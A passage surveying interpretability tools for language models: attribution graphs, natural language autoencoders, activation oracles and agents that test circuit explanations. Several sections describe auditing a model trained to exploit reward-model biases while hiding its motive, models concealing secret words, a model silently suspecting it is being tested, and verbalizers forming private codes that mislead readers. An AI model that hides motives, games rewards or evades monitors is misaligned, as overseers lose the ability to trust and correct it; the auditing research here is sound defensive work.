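In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) tested automatic grouping on a larger scale. They ran Gemma 2 2B on four or five related prompts, such as "A state in the United States is Texas", and recorded where each latent fired. Fixed rules then assigned each latent a role and a name. For the Dallas prompt, this method sorted 458 of the graph's 1,182 latents into eight groups.

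To test the groups, they suppressed the latents for one answer and amplified those for another, without freezing attention. A swap from Texas to California, for example, should change the answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". As a null baseline, they did the same with random latents from the same layers.

| Task | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
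| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

On state capitals, steering the most influential latents regardless of their labels worked only 4.2% of the time, so the labels add information. In a separate comparison on 49 swaps to Texas, the automatic groups worked 40 times and the human groups 38 times, effectively a tie.

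These rates are for the best of seven combinations of groups per pair, after searching for a strength that works. The random baseline used the same selection and search, so they don't explain the gap. But one of the combinations changes only the latents for the answer. Amplifying "say Sacramento" can produce "Sacramento" whether or not the model normally reaches its answer through the state. A successful swap is therefore stronger evidence for the labels than for the two-step mechanism.

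### The same behaviour on other prompts

A latent in one graph may be missing from another even when the model does the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all of them. A latent that looks like "say 'during'" in one graph must therefore represent something narrower. Larger transcoders had even more specific latents.

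*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found more overlap in graphs that trace how a model comes to represent a concept, such as toxicity or sentiment, rather than how it chooses a token. Across 100 prompts per concept, the graphs shared a core but differed at the periphery. The latents that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random latent. Most latents are inactive on any given prompt, so a random latent rarely appears, and one that appears 21 times as often may still be missing from some graphs. Checking whether two prompts use the same mechanism therefore requires comparing groups of latents with similar roles, and the result again depends on how a person or program grouped and labelled them.

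## Natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text

A person or a language model has to put SAE latents and attribution graphs into words. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) instead takes one activation from the subject model and writes a few short paragraphs of English about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like an SAE, an NLA learns by reconstructing activations, so nobody has to label what the activations mean.

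### A round trip through English

An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the subject model. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation of it. The *reconstructor*, which keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads the explanation and predicts the activation. If h is the activation, z the explanation and ĥ(z) the prediction, the loss is

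L = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

over many activations and the explanations that the verbalizer writes for them. The team scaled every activation to length 1 first. Training has three steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next.
2. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the summary.
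3. The verbalizer writes explanations for new activations. Reinforcement learning makes explanations with a small reconstruction error more likely, while the reconstructor learns from the same explanations.

The first two steps are called the warm start. In early experiments without it, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text even though reconstruction improved. Step 3 also penalizes drifting too far from the style of the summaries. The loss itself does not require explanations to be readable or true.

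The team reports reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), the same measure that researchers use for SAEs:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4. After reinforcement learning, the NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An explanation usually mixes claims about the text so far, guesses about what comes next, and statements about what the model is planning or suspects. Taken at face value, these are representation claims. They describe what information the activation encodes, but not which part of the activation encodes it or how later layers use it. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation does not contain, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge.

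### Russian answers to English prompts

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian at tokens well before "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the team changed it to "champagne". The explanations suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian.

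The team then examined five transcripts, each switching to a different language, and counted how often the explanations mentioned each language. The explanations persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply, starting long before the reply began. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was not just naming languages at random.

The researchers suspected that the model was so sensitive to signs of a user's native language because of faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to guess the original language from faint clues. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

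Looking for the data tested the hypothesis, because the data might not have existed. Finding it is weaker evidence that these examples caused all the language switching. Showing that would require retraining the model without them. The NLA also supplied only part of the hypothesis. Its text indicated what the model believed about the user, and people worked out what kind of data could have produced that belief.

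In another case, a rigged tool gave Opus 4.6 492 as the answer to a sum that equals 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Both cases follow the team's recommended workflow of using the NLA to generate a hypothesis and a slower method to check it.

### Editing an explanation to steer the model

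The reconstructor also makes it possible to test an explanation by changing its words. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 usually ends the next line of the couplet with "rabbit". The explanation at the line break already mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. If Δ is the edited prediction minus the original one, they changed the model's activation at the line break to

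h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

A stricter test replaced the activation with one reconstructed from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier work had located the planning. An NLA reads only one layer, so a failed edit may mean that the plan matters at another layer.

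The rhyme result could simply reflect that adding a "mouse" direction makes any model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number, but a line of code in it rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after random steering of the same kind, although the edit did not mention odd numbers as the goal. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

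### How often the claims are true

To measure accuracy, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 split each explanation into claims and checked them against the text.

| Type of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
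| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

Claims about specific names and quotations were therefore wrong about three times out of four. Most false claims were at least related to the text. For example, one explanation of a passage on Korean history named a famous Joseon chronicle that the passage had not mentioned.

The team generated explanations for the last ten tokens of each text, and claims from the final token were more likely to be true if they also appeared at earlier tokens. This may be partly because themes recur more easily than details and are more often true. Looking for repeated themes is still sensible advice, and the language-switching case relied on such a pattern.

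These figures cover only claims about the input text. An explanation's claim that the model suspects it is being tested cannot be checked against that text, and the error rate for such claims could be higher or lower.

The NLAs Anthropic released for open models seem less accurate. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a language model check the NLAs' claims against the source text. In a separate test, the same language model read only the explanation and had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options.

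| Subject model | True continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

Some of the unsupported claims may be reasonable guesses about what comes next, but many are errors. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation gave three names, all wrong. A reader could still tell from the explanation that the text was about someone's real name, which is enough to recognise the continuation.

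Researchers disagree about whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs on three open models and found that an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose as reconstruction improved, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96.

### Good reconstruction from false text

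If false claims made reconstruction much worse, training would remove them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a weak effect of this kind, in which deleting a true claim from an explanation raised reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. The pattern was noisy, and later experiments suggest that training favours true claims only slightly.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a July 2026 experiment in which researchers replaced the Claude-written summaries with versions in which they had asked Claude to make every statement false. They then trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way. It reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal NLA, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible given the text, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

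The false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have given the reconstructor much of the information it needed. The subject model was small, and the experiment used 20,000 documents, whereas Anthropic's setup for the same model used 100,000. Even the normal NLA was far less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the exact figures may not apply to larger models. But the result shows that a good FVE is possible with almost no true claims.

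Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative in explanations from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA and measured whether reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims made a detectable difference. This is a lower bound because the test is insensitive. In a control, it detected a topic only 28% of the time, even though the activation encoded it. Reconstruction also survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so the reconstruction score seems to depend on the explanation's gist.

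Probes trained on the activations were about three times less accurate at recovering specific facts than at recovering the gist. Many details may therefore be missing from the activations, or at least hard to read from them, and a verbalizer that has learned to write detailed text will fill them in.

Denamganaï proves more generally that no reconstruction score, however high, can rule out text that is wrong when taken at face value. Suppose the verbalizer swaps the words "Spanish" and "Russian" in its output, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. Every reconstruction stays the same, and so does every score based on it, but a person reading the text now gets the wrong language each time.

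The proof doesn't show that real NLAs use such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which is evidence against hidden codes in their models. In Dingeto's artificial setting, where he knew the true content of every activation, the two parts developed private codes in all five standard runs. The reconstructor relied on false wording that an independently trained reconstructor could not use. Denamganaï found signs of a private convention in the released NLA for Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

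He also directly tested whether explanations help a reader reject false claims. For each of about 95 real conversations per model, a language model wrote one true account and several fluent false ones that changed one or two facts. Another language model ranked the accounts. When it read the NLA's explanation, the ranking model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, where 0% is the score with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking. With the transcript, it scored 92% to 100%. But readers of the explanations could identify fairly well which conversation an account came from.

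### Identifying an activation and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this gap follows from what training rewards. They imagine an explanation that makes two claims: an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to predict the right activation. The second, which describes what the activation does, could be false without lowering the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words changed the prediction.

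Changing "reward" to "penalty" changed the model's behaviour, which could be taken as evidence that claims about the activation's role sometimes matter. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words picked out a state that affects the output. They argue that this state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, and that all three would respond to the same edit.

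The argument shows that reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true account of what an activation does, but how often the accounts are false is an empirical question. True accounts might still give better reconstructions on average, but the deletion experiment tested only claims about the input, so there is little evidence either way. Šekrst and Geld propose reporting claims about the input separately from claims about what the activation does, and testing the latter by intervention. A researcher could edit one clause and, if the reconstruction changes, steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions to see whether it behaves as the clause predicts.

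### Changing what training rewards

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds of reinforcement learning, then added 50 more in which Claude Opus 4.8 rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The NLAs' claims about the text became substantially more accurate. On other tests, they got clearly worse only at detecting concepts that the team had added to the model's activations.

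The timing of the accuracy reward mattered, because rewarding accuracy throughout training reduced false claims mainly by making the explanations vague. For a passage about a Korean language programme at a university, the ordinary NLA made up a Korean club at Loyola Chicago, while the one rewarded throughout described an academic event "likely" involving language or culture. The judge could check only claims about the text and its likely continuations, so the method doesn't directly reward accurate claims about the model's reasoning.

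Bazzani and Mossing also followed several abilities over the course of training. All of them improved in the first 100 rounds, but then they diverged:

- The explanations kept getting better at revealing a secret word that a model had learned to conceal.
- They stopped improving at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.
- They got worse at naming a plausible method behind the model's answer to a maths problem, and at revealing when a book was written.

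Reconstruction improved throughout. The team suggests that longer training may push out information that helps an auditor but does little for reconstruction. The NLA with the highest FVE may therefore be worse for answering some of an auditor's questions.

The plateau on hints may instead occur because the activation contains little information about what the model would have done without the hint. But when Denamganaï ran a similar test on two other models, a linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, while the explanations never mentioned the hint. So in at least some cases, the verbalizer omits information that the activation contains.

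Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. They point out that a single prediction can reflect only the average of all the activations that fit an explanation. If μ is that average, the lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The word "horizontal" rules out up and down, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. The lowest possible average error is 2 with or without the word, so training doesn't reward including it.

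Their version, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards explanations that help remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy could be either "up" or "right", the word "horizontal" in the explanation identifies it as "right". Compared with the team's own standard NLAs, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma, and from 81% to 73% for a third model, Apertus. The explanations remained about as useful for answering questions, but most of their claims were still unsupported or contradicted.

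### Audits with NLAs and with SAEs

A tool can provide leads even when most of the details it gives are wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training included invented research about 52 biases supposedly shared by *reward models*, the separate models that score a language model's answers during training. One such bias was a liking for chocolate in recipes. The model had learned to exploit most of these biases while concealing why.

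An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour. It could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's explanations across the response, and found that they described the behaviour as a known reward model bias.

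SAEs did not reliably help, with or without the training data. They had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. The team had trained both the SAEs and the verbalizer on general text that did not include the invented research. An SAE has to learn its dictionary from that text, whereas the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained the research. This advantage is legitimate, because an auditor of a real model could also start from a copy. But some of the knowledge in the verbalizer's output may have come from its own weights instead of the activation.

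The absolute success rate was also low, at one run in seven or eight, and an auditor of a real model would not know which runs had found the right answer. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found, and it gave no benefit when they could search only the early training data, where the invented research was easy to find. An NLA trained on a later layer did not mention reward models.

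Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. The team sampled 50 tokens per transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the explanations indicated that the model suspected an evaluation. This happened on 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In one scenario, an explanation included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model never mentioned a test in its reasoning.

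The rate mostly changed as expected when the researchers rewrote prompts to be more realistic, or steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation encoding only the artificial style of a prompt would change in the same way. The experiments therefore support the claim that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but are weaker evidence that the model believes it is being tested.

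A common worry about such tools is *text inversion*, where the verbalizer reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and then comments on that text. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026) controlled for this by giving identical prompts to twelve fine-tuned models, each concealing the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The prompts contained none of these words. Anthropic's released NLAs, with no extra training, named the right word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

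In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and used the NLA to describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most models of this kind. The method was less effective at detecting that fine-tuning had made a model misaligned, and specialised methods for comparing models still did better at that task.

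NLAs require a lot of compute, which limits how widely auditors can use them. Reinforcement learning for the Gemma-3-27B NLA took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, and Anthropic's NLAs generate about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Most of those explanations would be irrelevant anyway. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million explanations for four sets of transcripts that contained attacks, lies or secrets. On three of the sets, only 1.3% to 30% of positions had an explanation that mentioned the problem. On those sets, explaining a well-chosen 5% of positions preserved about 96% of the success rate. The layout of the chat was usually a better guide to choosing positions than signals from the model's computation.

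### Activation oracles

*Activation oracles* are a supervised alternative to NLAs. An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the subject model that receives activations together with a question, such as whether the user seems to be a native speaker, and answers in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained them on about a million examples with known answers. The examples included questions about a hidden system prompt, yes-or-no questions about the text, and requests for the tokens before or after the activation.

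The oracles did well on tasks unlike those they were trained on. When models concealed a secret word, the oracles found it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. They also matched or beat the best existing method on three of four auditing tasks. Training an oracle for the 70-billion-parameter Llama took only 90 GPU hours.

An NLA is more useful than an oracle when the auditor doesn't know what to ask. In the language-switching case, nobody would have thought to ask whether the model represented the user as Russian. The wording of a question can also influence an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by up to 10%. When they asked one about a request to bypass electronic locks, it produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

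Text inversion affects oracles too, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that it makes them hard to evaluate. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also reports that an oracle's stated confidence gives almost no information about whether its answer is correct. In Denamganaï's ranking test, a reader with an oracle's answer scored 19%, within the range for NLA explanations, so direct supervision did not solve the problem of telling true accounts from false ones.

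## Research agents that propose and test explanations

Natural language autoencoders and activation oracles turn an activation into a claim but do not test it. A *research agent* is a language model that can also run experiments on the subject model and revise its claims in response. Most such agents repeat the same loop:

1. Observe: collect activations, attention patterns or other data about one part of the subject model.
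2. Propose: write a hypothesis about what that part does.
3. Intervene: predict what a change to the model or its input should do, then write and run the code.
4. Revise: keep the hypothesis, narrow it, or discard it and return to step 2.

These agents produce a written claim about how a component or latent works, plus a record of the prompts, code and results behind it. Readers who doubt the claim can rerun the experiments, which they can't do with a one-shot label.

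The idea goes back to MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues built in 2024 to study vision models. Liu and colleagues describe it as a vision-language model with tools for generating test images and selecting representative ones, which it uses repeatedly to work out what a unit responds to. In earlier methods, people decided which experiments to run and the language model only interpreted the results.

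Letting an agent choose its own experiments is expensive. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), rerunning MAIA with a newer language model cost about $65 for 100 neurons in one vision model and $116 for 100 in another. About 10 neurons in the first model and 20 in the second got no description on the first attempt. Choi and colleagues had paid less than 5 cents per neuron to label neurons in Llama.

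### Circuits with known roles

Measuring how often an agent is right requires circuits whose workings are already known. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark of 84 such circuits called AgenticInterpBench. Each began as a short program, such as one that counts or sorts tokens, which a compiler turned into transformer weights. Compiled weights differ from those of real models, so researchers working on an earlier benchmark had retrained the transformers to make their weights more natural while keeping each step of the program in a known component. Khan and colleagues call the results *semi-synthetic*.

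The team read each program and wrote down what the 163 components do. Each component also got one of five tags:

| Tag | Role | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at one position | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | 32 |
| Indicator | Detects a property of one token | 15 |
| Router | Moves content from one position to another | 11 |

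Their agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), receives the circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. One of the models computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the input "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model, HyVE analysed the first MLP layer as follows:

1. It compared the layer's outputs on different tokens. Outputs for "x" were about 2.65 away from those for other letters, which differed from one another by at most 0.07.
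2. It proposed that the layer marks whether each token is "x".
3. It replaced the layer's output on an "x" with its output on another letter, and then did the reverse. The effects were 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 means that the model's answer changed completely.
4. It accepted the hypothesis and later tagged the layer as an indicator, which is correct.

HyVE did less well on the attention head that computes the fraction. It claimed that the head attends mainly to positions with an "x". The head actually attends equally to all positions up to the current one, so the average of the markers equals the fraction. A preference for "x" would make the result too high. To test its claim, HyVE planned to replace the head's output with an average and check whether the answers got worse. They would get worse under either explanation, so this experiment could not have exposed the mistake.

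### Scores and failures

The table shows HyVE's results with four language models.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct descriptions of the task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

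For the second row, two language models rated each description as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or correct (1), and the lower rating counted. These ratings agreed well with human judges' ratings.

An agent could get a tag score close to Qwen's 0.67 without running any experiments. In this benchmark, mappers, combiners and indicators are always MLP layers, and aggregators and routers are always attention heads, so calling every MLP layer a mapper and every head an aggregator would score 0.64. The description scores are more informative, but the best is only 0.59.

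An agent can also describe the task correctly without understanding the circuit, because it has examples of the inputs and outputs. HyVE is instructed to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the circuits. Each described the task correctly 77% of the time, but Claude Code intervened on the model for only 15 circuits. It relied on observation alone for 12 and never loaded the model for the other 4.

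To find out where HyVE fails, the team examined its work on 17 components by hand. With the three commercial models, the hypotheses nearly always followed from the observations. The test plans were less reliable. Human judges rated from 0 to 2 how well each plan tested its hypothesis, and the average scores were 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini, 1.24 for Claude and 0.71 for Qwen. The judges agreed only moderately, so small differences between models mean little.

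GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but almost half of its code failed. Common errors included arrays of the wrong shape and positions that were off by one because of the start-of-text token. HyVE gets five attempts to run code at each stage and three hypotheses per component. If it finds no support for any of the three, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

Removing HyVE's testing stage lowered description quality by only 0.01 to 0.07, depending on the language model, and the task score by only 0.01 to 0.14, so most of what HyVE gets right is already in its first guess. But someone studying a new circuit has no known correct explanation to compare guesses against, and still needs the tests to tell which ones to believe.

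### Three-number addition in Llama

Khan and colleagues also tested HyVE on a naturally trained model, Llama-3-8B, using the circuit that completes sums like "A+B+C=". Other researchers had published the circuit in 2025, after the reported training cutoffs of the commercial models, so those models were unlikely to have learned the answer in training.

The team chose ten components and worked out their roles with its own experiments. Five are heads that carry the three numbers to the last token, and one is an MLP layer that the model needs for accurate answers. The other four are decoys, which seem important under the *logit lens*, a method that converts a component's output directly into token scores, but have little or no effect when removed. For example, the last MLP layer's output points strongly towards the right answer, yet removing the layer only lowers accuracy from 100% to 99%.

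| Language model | Correct | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini often treated a logit-lens signal as proof that a component mattered. It had written the best descriptions on the semi-synthetic circuits, so success there may not carry over to real models. The evidence for this is limited, since the sample was only ten components from one circuit.

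Claude's work on head 16.1 shows how the loop can improve on a first hypothesis. HyVE first proposed that this head is the main carrier of the third number, C. Removing the head did not lower accuracy, so HyVE rejected the hypothesis. It then proposed that the head is a backup for two others, and predicted that removing it would matter once those two were gone. This prediction was correct. In the team's own version of the experiment, accuracy was 41% without the other two heads and 12% without all three. A one-shot explainer given the head's attention to C would probably have stopped at the first hypothesis.

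### Six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues tested a similar agent on six circuits that people had already explained. These covered IOI in two models, Greater-Than, completing acronyms, recalling the colour of an object, and tracking which object is in which box. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1 and could use the logit lens, activation patching and attention patterns. After each round of experiments, it wrote several competing hypotheses and chose what to test next. A separate step grouped components with similar roles. Over repeated runs, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component analysis.

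Many of the agent's experiments were sensible. To study head 9.9, one of the name movers in the IOI circuit, it replaced "gave" with other verbs, swapped the order of the names, and added a third person. It concluded that the head finds the person who is not acting and promotes that name, which is close to the published role. It also said that this specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had tested.

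For comparison, the team gave the same language model the output of the same tools on ten prompts and asked for an explanation in a single pass. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the roles in the original paper. The agent did no better overall than this single-pass method.

The extra experiments may not have helped, or the scoring may have been too coarse to show that they did. Greater-Than, for example, has only two published roles, one for all the MLP layers and one for all the attention heads. GPT-5 could therefore match an explanation correctly even if the explanation revealed only whether the component was an MLP layer or an attention head.

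The published roles can also be wrong. The agent's experiments did not consistently show the expected pattern for the "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M, so the team rechecked the head and found that it fits its name only 42% of the time. The answers from both the agent and the one-shot prompt also differed from the paper on box tracking for several of its 40 "value fetcher" heads, which supposedly attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about. When Haklay and colleagues checked these 40 heads on 500 examples, only 12 attended most to the right object more than half the time, and one did so in just 2% of cases. Scoring an agent by its agreement with the paper would penalise it for reporting such discrepancies.

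### Remembered answers

An agent may also be able to give the published answer before it starts investigating. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without giving it tools or web access, it described five of the seven classes of heads, correctly listed all 16 heads in those classes, and misplaced only two heads.

The agent's reasoning gave little sign of this knowledge. It never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper. Its account of the circuit also contained mistakes, so imperfect results do not rule out memorisation. Claude did not recall the paper on box tracking but could outline a broadly similar algorithm from one example prompt. An agent can therefore score well on a familiar kind of task by guessing.

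To find out whether the agent relied on its experiments at all, the team replaced the results with a mixture:

(1 − α) · real result + α · shuffled result

Performance hardly changed up to an α of 0.7, then fell substantially. The fall shows that the agent relied on the evidence and not only on what it remembered.

The stable results at lower noise are harder to interpret. Suppose a head puts 0.87 of its attention on the right name. With α at 0.7, that name keeps about 0.26, and a random token gets about 0.61. Any one result is misleading, but the right name keeps some of its attention on every prompt, while the false peak moves around. The agent could have noticed this pattern or filled in the answer from memory. The drop at high noise doesn't show which happened, because a model that has memorized the answer may still abandon it when the results seem to contradict it.

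Semi-synthetic circuits avoid most of this problem because there is no published analysis of each component for an agent to recall. Khan and colleagues left the two IOI models out of their benchmark for this reason.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a way to evaluate an agent's groups without a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model. For each pair, the team swapped the weights that determine where the heads attend (KQ) and, separately, those that determine what they write (OV). They measured each change in the output with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, and defined the distance between the heads as

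½ · (√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

A *silhouette score* then compares each head's average distance to its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all heads. It approaches 1 when heads are much closer to their own group and is negative when they are closer to another group.

| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent (average) | One-shot prompt (average) |
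|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups scored better than random on every task, but usually worse than the published ones. Even the published groups scored far below 1, so either their heads only loosely share a function or weight swapping is a poor measure of shared function. The score also doesn't depend on the agent's descriptions, so a well-formed group of heads would score the same even if the agent had completely misunderstood what they do. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept.

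### Agents that refine labels

Other agents work on SAE latents, where the loop of proposing and testing can fix overly broad labels. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with the ten texts that activate a latent most and has GPT-5 write four hypotheses. GPT-5 writes a new test sentence for each hypothesis, and the system measures how strongly the latent responds. GPT-5 then accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis, or tries another sentence.

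A one-shot label for one latent in Qwen3-4B described it as responding to English contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the latent, and narrowed the label to "can't". Standard scoring on random texts could easily have missed the error.

The team compared SAGE with one-shot labels from Neuronpedia on two measures. *Generative accuracy* is the share of sentences written to fit the label that activate the latent at least half as strongly as its highest activation on the original ten texts. *Predictive accuracy* is similar to the simulation score. The table gives averages over four layers, with ten latents per layer.

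| Subject model | Generative, one-shot | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one-shot | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

SAGE's generative gains are large, but the generative measure closely resembles the test that SAGE uses to revise its labels. Its predictive gains are much smaller. SAGE also builds its test sentences from hypotheses about the strongest activations, so it is good at finding texts that a label wrongly includes but may never test those that the label wrongly excludes. A label that covers only one of a latent's several triggers could still get a perfect generative score.

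*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses a similar loop with 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 that should not. The agent ranks the original label and up to four revised ones on seven measures. It ranked a revised label first for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

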